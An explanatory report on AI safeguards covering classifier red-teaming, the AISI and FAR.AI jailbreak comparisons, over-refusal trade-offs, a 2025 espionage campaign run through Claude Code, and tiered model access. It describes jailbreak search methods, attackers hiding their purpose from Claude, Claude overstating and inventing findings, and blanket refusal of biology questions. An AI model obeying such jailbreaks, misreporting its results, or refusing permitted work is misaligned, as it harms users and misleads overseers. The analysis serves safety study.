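Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, which they define as a single attack that gets all eight test questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The test did produce one high-risk vulnerability, the paper's term for an attack that reaches that standard on more than five of the eight questions. It took 30 hours to find. Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of questions in a subject. An attack that works on six or seven of the eight questions could well count as universal by that definition, so the headline result depends on the stricter one.

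The ranking of the four systems is also based on very few events. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If the final system were no stronger, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that attempts are independent. The evidence favours the final system over the 2025 design, but not conclusively, and it does not show whether the final system is stronger than the version without a probe.

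A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. During the bounty, no single attack got all eight questions past the version of the two-stage system that had no probe. Expert red-teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Five thousand refusals a day

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals a day on a service that handles 10 million daily exchanges. At 0.38% there would be 38,000, and at the prototype's 44%, 4.4 million.

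Nearly all of these refusals would be mistakes, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody has published the actual rate of such requests. Suppose they make up one exchange in a million, or ten a day, and the classifiers catch 95% of them. About 5,000 daily refusals would then include nine or ten real attempts, so more than 99.8% of the people refused would have done nothing wrong.

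If a stricter threshold raised detection to 99% but doubled the refusals, the service would stop an extra 0.4 attempts a day and refuse another 5,000 harmless exchanges, or 12,500 for each additional attempt it stopped. A better classifier could reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold of an existing one reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

This is why false refusals, rather than missed attacks, usually determine how strict a filter can be. Both teams therefore fixed the share of harmless conversations they were willing to refuse, then looked for the best detection within that limit.

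The refusals also affect some users more than others. If 1% of the 10 million exchanges concern chemistry or biology and all the refusals are among those, people asking about these subjects are refused 5% of the time. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The probe on its own also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

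The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed attack could do as well as how rare attacks are. Let *H* be the harm from answering a dangerous request and *r* the harm from refusing a harmless one. Refusing makes sense when the probability of danger is above *r* / (*H* + *r*). If *H* is a million times *r*, this threshold is about one in a million, and a developer should refuse many requests that are almost certainly innocent. But *H* is extremely hard to estimate, because it depends on whether the person could have found the answer elsewhere and whether they could act on it.

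### What current Claude models use

Anthropic faced this calculation again with Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model than those in either paper. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the whole launch for weeks or months while refining the classifier.

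Anthropic then rewrote the constitution with help from outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In August, the company reported that biology-related interventions had fallen by about 85%. Most everyday health questions and biology lessons now get through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remain restricted. The method is recognisably the one from 2025, though Anthropic does not mention probes in this account.

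When the classifier fires on a request to Fable 5, the service now sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, instead of refusing. The user can see the switch. A false positive therefore gives the user a weaker answer rather than none, so Anthropic can set a stricter threshold without annoying users more. Switching models openly is also more honest than secretly degrading answers, a tactic US agencies recommend against suspected distillers.

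SecurityWeek reported early data showing that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any such switch, so up to 5% had at least one. That 5% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of exchanges, because a session may contain dozens of exchanges and the early data covered cybersecurity as well as biology.

The latest model, Fable 5.2, still relies on safeguards of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes strong protections in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply to use the same underlying model under the name Mythos. Much more therefore depends on the classifiers than in 2025. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it kept Fable 5's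 biological safeguards for that model.

### Subjects, tests and released weights

The published results cover weapons of mass destruction, where a developer can write fairly clear rules and most customers never ask about anything close to the forbidden material. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders ask nearly the same questions, so Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin and accepts that some harmless work will be blocked. After one reported bypass, Anthropic added a classifier that stops that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is a good result against a known attack, but it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a new one.

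Anthropic also designed the tests, chose the questions, graded the answers and decided which jailbreaks counted. It invited outsiders to attack the systems and published embarrassing results, including those from the public challenge. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research group FAR.AI also tested versions of the 2026 system. Outside tests like these are a better basis for comparing companies. Both papers report tests of a chatbot on a fixed list of questions. Sharma and colleagues left open how well the classifiers would work in other settings, such as with an agent carrying out a long task.

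The software around a classifier can also fail. During the prototype's test, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. The classifier had worked, but a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after it flagged an answer.

None of these filters, including probes, protects a model once its weights are public, because anyone who runs a copy can leave them out. A company that hosts an open-weight model could run its own classifiers, but a customer who objects can move to another host. Theft of the weights would have the same effect as release, so Fable's classifiers can restrict public access to abilities that Anthropic considers dangerous only while the servers that hold its weights are secure.

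## Independent tests of guardrails by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI

The two most informative public tests of several companies' guardrails come from AISI and FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Their results seem to conflict. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had broken the guardrails of every system it tested over two years. In July 2026, FAR.AI ranked four leading models, having failed to break the guardrails of two of them.

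### Measuring a guardrail by effort

Both groups measured how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI counted hours of expert work, and FAR.AI estimated the cost in dollars. These measures are better than a refusal rate for judging how well guardrails resist a determined attacker, because such a person keeps trying after the first refusal.

A successful attack sets an upper limit on a guardrail's strength. If an expert breaks through in seven hours, the guardrail can hold for at most seven hours against someone equally skilled and lucky, and a better attacker might need less time. A failed attack shows only that one method, used for a certain time, did not work.

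The time and money needed to find a jailbreak don't show how easily others can use it. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, other people can use it almost for free until the provider blocks it. These measures also leave out the chance that the provider will notice the attempts and close the account. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that current evaluations mostly ignore access controls and monitoring after release, and that there is no agreed way to judge whether a guardrail is effective.

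### AISI's findings up to 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. With these jailbreaks, they obtained answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no guardrails.

The main sign of progress came from comparing two leading systems released six months apart. Using a weakness that was already public, an expert needed ten minutes to get the older system to answer requests about biological misuse. The newer one took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

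This 40-fold increase compares two systems rather than measuring a trend. AISI did not name the systems or state whether the same company made both, so some of the increase may reflect differences between companies. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. For other harmful requests, the testers often found jailbreaks much more easily, even on the same model, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

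Protection varied just as widely between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Open-weight models and some of the less well-defended hosted models were quick to break, so keeping the weights private is of little benefit to a company that neglects its defences.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected from a public competition on AI agent security. A linear fit based on GPQA scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). This comparison used different tests from those that produced the ten-minute and seven-hour results. AISI concluded that a guardrail's strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. A more capable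 model can be easier to attack if the model monitoring it is too weak to interpret all the text it checks.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI attacked the leading models of four companies in the same way and published their names. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team collected 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and another 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

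The team tried these jailbreaks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half the requests were technically detailed, and the rest were simpler and openly harmful. To save money, the team tested every combination on a few requests and ran only the promising ones on more. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. An automated grader checked whether each answer complied, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful content.

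| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

About 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject, compared with 6% of the random ones. Timm and colleagues found that the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

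A simple refusal test would have missed nearly all of this and made the four models look almost equally safe. When the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Fable 5 answered none.

Newer models were not always safer. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but found about as many or more in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3 for the other four subjects.

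### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 figures come from dividing the team's spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and many of the finds may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a more careful estimate, roughly:

cost = price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The adjusted estimates account for near-duplicates and include the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. They put the cost of a universal jailbreak for one subject at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where random search found none. The claim that both models broke for "under $300" is therefore true only of the simple average. Grok is still cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini, and even $581 would not deter a serious attacker. But the estimates assume that the attacker already has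 FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), goes further than the technical report by describing $58 as enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". But $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one subject, and most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in only one. None worked in biology, on Grok or any other model.

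Grading errors may explain some of that success in biology. People who checked 600 of the grader's decisions found that it rarely marked a safe answer as harmful but missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. A jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests might therefore have been counted as successful on only about 48, short of the 54 needed. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because the same grader detected the ten biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3. All four companies' services also blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before they reached the model. Google's and xAI's services blocked none of the explosives requests at that stage and relied on the model to refuse. Like AISI, FAR.AI seems to have found that companies protect biology first.

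The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. It is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biology results of the other two models because it reflects how much FAR.AI tested. If three in every thousand combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time, so the test can rule out only success rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence. Among more than 100 million combinations, some 300,000 could still be working jailbreaks. They would be hard to find by random sampling, but a better method might find one for much less than $14,000.

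### The proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. The standard requires a developer to have reasonable, up-to-date defences. It also requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds in FAR.AI's collection reliably produces usable help with the five subjects. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use, including filters and monitors that check a model's reasoning or internal activity. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services.

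A model that fails the standard has a weakness its developer could have fixed with publicly described methods. But a model that passes may still be insecure, because version 1.0 covers only fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the target. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which learn from the model's responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against such models. The standard is therefore a reasonable test of whether a developer has neglected its defences, but a poor test of whether a very dangerous model is safe to release.

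It also doesn't measure false refusals, so a service that refused every question would pass. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, before Anthropic announced that it had relaxed its near-total block on biology questions, and the service stopped all 360 plain requests before they reached the model. The model may be just as hard to jailbreak now, but the July test cannot show that. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The GovAI paper similarly recommends that developers report false refusals, separately for each form in which they offer a model.

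### Six hours with GPT-5.5

AISI and FAR.AI got opposite results on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for hacking in six hours. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. FAR.AI tried its 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert ones around the start of July and found no universal jailbreak in any subject.

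The results are compatible because AISI's experts could study the model's responses and change their approach, while FAR.AI's combinations were fixed in advance. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, six hours of work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the minimum that FAR.AI's method would suggest. OpenAI had also updated its guardrails after AISI's test, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. A configuration problem in the version AISI received prevented it from confirming that the updates worked.

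A fixed method is good for ranking models because it tests each one the same way, and anyone with the software can repeat it on the next release. Expert attacks give a better idea of what a skilled opponent could do, but the result depends on who the experts are, how well they know the system and when they stop. If either group failed to find a jailbreak, one could still exist. Poireault reported that FAR.AI tested Fable 5 just after it had returned with a new filter, following a bypass that had led to US export controls.

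Other people may also have found jailbreaks that they cannot discuss. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, describes secrecy agreements that prevent publication and usage policies that forbid testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, so he has direct experience of the problem and some stake in how the companies solve it.

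### Results since July

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their defences. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have published a detailed reply. An August test by F5 (2026), a company that sells security products, supported part of the ranking, also placing Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest among the models it had added that month. A later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* places xAI's newer Grok 4.7 High third, behind two Claude models. F5's method differs from FAR.AI's, so this doesn't show whether the newer Grok would meet FAR.AI's standard.

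Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more recent models and measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. A successful attempt need not be a universal jailbreak, so these figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices or AISI's hours.

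None of these measures shows how much harm a jailbreak could do. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity rating like the one security teams use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating depends on the abilities a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A jailbreak that took months to find could still rate as severe if anyone could then copy it.

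### The adaptation buffer

AISI argues that guardrails are worth building even if experts can break every one, because they delay misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so many developers will eventually have one, and some will not protect it. Strong guardrails on the most capable and widely used models can still delay the point at which harmful uses become cheap and easy. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate an ability and when attackers can use it. In that time, defenders can put the ability to good use, governments can make rules, and society can prepare.

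The length of the buffer can be written as:

*B* = min(*J*, *W*, *O*) − *K*

*K* is the date when defenders learn of the ability. *J* is when attackers can routinely get past the leading model's guardrails, *W* is when a poorly guarded hosted model gains the same ability, and *O* is when an open-weight model does. The buffer runs from *K* to the earliest of the other three dates. Suppose defenders learn of an ability in January, a poorly guarded hosted model gains it in March, and an open-weight model follows in July. The buffer is then two months, and the leading developer can't lengthen it by improving its own guardrails.

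FAR.AI similarly argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. But this holds only if the less guarded model is equally useful, and FAR.AI measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct or how much they would help. A poorly guarded model a year behind does not end the buffer for the newest abilities. FAR.AI's results are a strong reason to worry about *W*, but they don't establish its date.

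AISI's seven hours seem to add little delay for *J*, since a state or a well-organised criminal group could easily pay for them. The delay is longer for people without expertise, who may gain most from a model's help. In an AISI study, non-experts who used leading models to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version, compared with a group that had only the internet. Writing workable instructions is still a long way from carrying them out. The longer delay for novices could also disappear overnight if an expert published a jailbreak, so it depends on providers finding and blocking new ones quickly.

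For *O*, AISI cited outside data in 2025 that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. F5 observed in August 2026 that the gap in ability was narrowing but the gap in security was not. In December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also did worst in a new comparison of how AI agents behave. For some hacking abilities, the lag has already ended, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, matched a restricted Anthropic model.

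The argument also assumes that defenders notice an ability early, which depends on good testing. When AISI improved the software that let one leading model use its tools, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Earlier tests had therefore underestimated what the model could do. If attackers discover such an improvement before testers do, *K* comes too late and the buffer could be negative.

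A few months may be enough to fix a widely used program whose developers respond quickly. Preparing hospitals and vaccine production for a new biological threat would probably take years, so guardrails in biology would have to hold much longer to give the same benefit. Defenders also need to use the model's capabilities while attackers are kept out. A filter that blocks everyone, including virologists, slows the preparation it is supposed to allow time for. This is one reason GovAI's researchers recommend separate access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight where the developer relaxes the model's restrictions.

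## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding assistant, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic disclosed the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention.

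### Targets, intrusions and errors

The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The other attempts may have failed, or Anthropic may have lacked the evidence to confirm that they succeeded, since it could see what happened on Claude but not inside the targets' networks.

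People chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a victim's data, and a human operator reviewed the results in 5 to 20 minutes.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk since then, judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in AISI's tests.

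Anthropic also made an error in its summary, which first gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The speed matters because Anthropic used it as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person typing, so the corrected figure is still evidence of automation, but it is weak evidence of how much skill or judgement the model contributed.

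### Doubts about the evidence

Outside researchers disagreed about how much the disclosure established. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has been in their networks. He also said that the techniques were all standard and that existing security products could detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. This may have helped those organisations, but the public still could not check the account.

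Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, and how often people had to step in. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was harsher. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, he told a US senator alarmed by the case that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate AI, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence but does not make its account false.

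The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret because Anthropic's full account applies it to "tactical" work, while the summary applies it to the whole campaign. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Claude's share would presumably be lower if that work were counted. He also said the operation was "not fully automatic" and estimated that it would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. If he is right, Claude let a few skilled people do much more, but the case does not show that an unskilled person could have done the same.

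CyberScoop overstated the number of breaches. Its article opens by saying that at least 30 organisations were breached, but that figure counts every organisation the attackers targeted.

Klein attributed the campaign to China partly because its infrastructure and behaviour resembled those of earlier state-sponsored groups, and because its targets would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said he could not reveal all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group with its own private models would use a closely watched American one, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen.

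Later cases suggest convenience as a simpler explanation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose colleagues were already running Chinese models on their own machines. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported two more groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT for covert propaganda. OpenAI could not determine why these groups chose an American model, but the cases suggest that doing so is fairly common and needs no special motive.

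### What each layer did

The operators hid their purpose from Claude. The defences around the model performed very differently:

| Layer | Result in the campaign |
|---|---|
| Limits on who can open an account | Anthropic does not sell access in China, yet the group obtained accounts |
| Refusal training | Did not stop Claude from carrying out the attacks |
| Monitoring | Detected the group because its activity was so sustained, but only after the attacks had begun |
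| Account bans | Cut the group off from Claude as Anthropic identified its accounts over ten days |
| Warnings to affected organisations and the authorities | Gave victims a chance to remove the intruders |

Monitoring and bans ended the group's use of Claude, but only after the group had entered some networks and taken data. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown.

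A ban also does not remove intruders from a network they have already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, who might not have needed Claude, so the warning probably mattered more to those victims than the ban.

Anthropic responded by improving the classifiers it uses to flag hacking and starting work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had added filters to its most capable models to block clearly prohibited requests as they arrive.

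### Context that a model cannot see

Eighteen months before Anthropic detected the campaign, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that models cannot prevent this kind of misuse on their own. Their essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, makes roughly this argument:

1. Whether an answer causes harm often depends on who wants it and what they do with it.
2. The model usually cannot see this, and an attacker can withhold or misrepresent it.
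3. When a harmful request and a harmless one look the same, the model must answer both or refuse both.
4. Defences against misuse must therefore lie mainly outside the model.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message to trick someone into opening a dangerous link or file. The message may be an ordinary email about a deadline, with the danger entirely in the link. A model that never sees the linked page could not reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refused to write any emails. Software that scans incoming mail and blocks known malicious sites is better able to stop the attack.

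The espionage campaign fits the argument well because the model has no independent way to check whether a network's owner agreed to an attack. That agreement separates a hired tester from a spy, and an attacker can lie about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider refusal training useless, and they make an exception for material such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful whoever asks for it. Even so, "mainly" is too strong for some subjects. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons of mass destruction support this view, because the text of a request on that subject often gives enough reason to refuse it.

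The essay also compares a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The comparison fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because providers of hosted models can see every request.

### What many requests reveal

Monitoring a whole account restores some of the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and call such monitoring a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model, because an investigator can consider hundreds of requests together, take time to decide, and sometimes compare the requests with an attack that has already happened.

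A simple calculation shows why numbers help. Suppose each request from an account is *r* times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest customer. If the requests are independent, then after *n* of them:

odds that the account belongs to an attacker = starting odds × *r*^*n*

If *r* is 1.02, a single request provides almost no evidence. A thousand such requests multiply the odds by about 400 million, which turns starting odds of one in a million into 400 to 1. A filter that judges each request separately would miss this cumulative evidence.

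Real requests are not independent, so the evidence builds up more slowly than this. More importantly, if an attacker's requests look exactly like an honest tester's, *r* is 1 and the provider can't tell the two apart, however many requests it sees. It then needs other evidence, such as payments, timing or the list of targets. A tester would rarely have permission to attack government agencies and chemical companies in several countries at once, so the campaign's targets were stronger evidence of its purpose than most individual requests could be. An attacker can also split the work among many accounts, as the companies accused of copying Claude did, so that no single account shows the pattern.

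Detection also depends on which patterns the provider looks for. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored the risk of each from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100. It had used Claude for 30 known attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. The group was unusual in how much of its operation it had automated, which a monitor that counted techniques would have missed. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing ways to detect such automation directly.

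### How quickly providers caught misuse in 2026

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published too little to show how well monitoring worked. Developers have since published many more cases, which show that they regularly catch serious misuse, often after it has done harm.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. In another, criminals stole a company's API key, the credential that lets its software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a real customer, so checking that customer's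 identity would not have exposed the thieves.

Anthropic reports that the method it documented in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Similar software is now publicly available, so it is less reassuring that the original campaign needed skilled people to build its own.

Some attacks now finish before a human investigation could begin. Anthropic describes one intruder who went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case from Google in which attackers broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a campaign to steal large numbers of login details in under six hours. Banning accounts over ten days may limit a long espionage campaign, but it is too slow to prevent attacks that take only a few hours.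 Stopping those requires automatic blocking, which has to act on less evidence and will probably block more legitimate security work.

In OpenAI's February case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning but apparently did not protect the target. The refusal was still useful to investigators because the user stayed on the service and revealed much more about the wider operation.

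Bans can have similarly limited effects. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described one Russian and one Iranian propaganda operation whose accounts OpenAI had closed. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Closing the ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped the centre's local employees from writing. Much of what it published appeared to be their original work, and they apparently did not know whom they were working for.

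Google also disables accounts and uses what it learns to improve its safeguards. It sees more than a company that monitors only its own model's traffic, because its security business investigates break-ins for the victims. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) drew on those investigations and on Gemini to report that attackers were moving from early experiments to using AI on an industrial scale. In November, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a growing shift from simple prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems.

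### Why caught cases do not give a detection rate

A provider can count the accounts it bans but not the ones it misses. If *N* accounts are misusing a model and the provider catches a share *d* of them, it observes only *C* = *d* × *N*. A company that bans 900 accounts in a year might have caught 90% of 1,000 attackers or 1% of 90,000. If it bans 1,800 the following year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have caught twice the share.

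The same problem affects the most striking trend in Anthropic's data. Among the 832 banned accounts, the share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving to riskier activities, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent all the bans, let alone the attackers Anthropic never noticed.

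Attackers who are caught probably also differ from those who aren't. Anthropic detected the espionage group because its activity was sustained, so a group that worked more slowly might have escaped detection. Anthropic also publishes only some of the cases it finds, and it warns that those in its September publication "aren't typical misuse". It found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models during that period, which is encouraging, but it may have missed some.

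John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, the published cases are a small fraction of the total. But much of that use may involve open-weight models, which no provider monitors, or harmless tasks such as translation.

Estimating *d* requires a second source of cases that does not depend on the provider's own detectors, which investigators who work for victims could supply. If they found 40 attacks that had used a particular hosted model, and its provider had already caught 10 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 25%. The true rate would probably be lower, because noisy attacks are easier for both sides to find. Investigators also often cannot tell which model an attacker used, if any. Google may be the best placed to make this estimate, since it has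 both a model provider's records and records from investigations for victims.

A provider could also pay outside testers to run simulated campaigns on its live service without warning the staff who monitor it. The share of these campaigns that staff caught, and how long they took, would directly measure detection of such attacks. The tests would not show how many real attackers there were, but they would give customers and governments a much better idea of how far to rely on monitoring than another list of banned accounts would.

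## Claude Fable and Mythos: limiting who may use a model

A provider can tell a hired security tester from a spy by checking who they are before they use the model. It can offer everyone a model with strict guardrails and give organisations it has vetted a version with fewer. Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered one underlying model in both forms, as Fable and Mythos.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

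In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations but not to the public. They received it through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools. By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On June 2, the company announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

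In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to release such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". The last tests may have finished during that week, but the quick change gave outsiders good reason to want to check the claim.

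Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation. At launch, the service passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to offer selected biologists a version that answered biology questions but still blocked hacking requests.

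| 2026 | Generally available | Vetted organisations only |
|---|---|---|
| April | None | Mythos Preview |
| June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the September release, which kept the same division. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the current version sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 is newer. Using an older substitute probably makes sense, because a filter that sent dangerous requests to a model nearly as good at hacking would rely heavily on that model's own guardrails. In the results accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, not far below Mythos 5.2's 89.6%.

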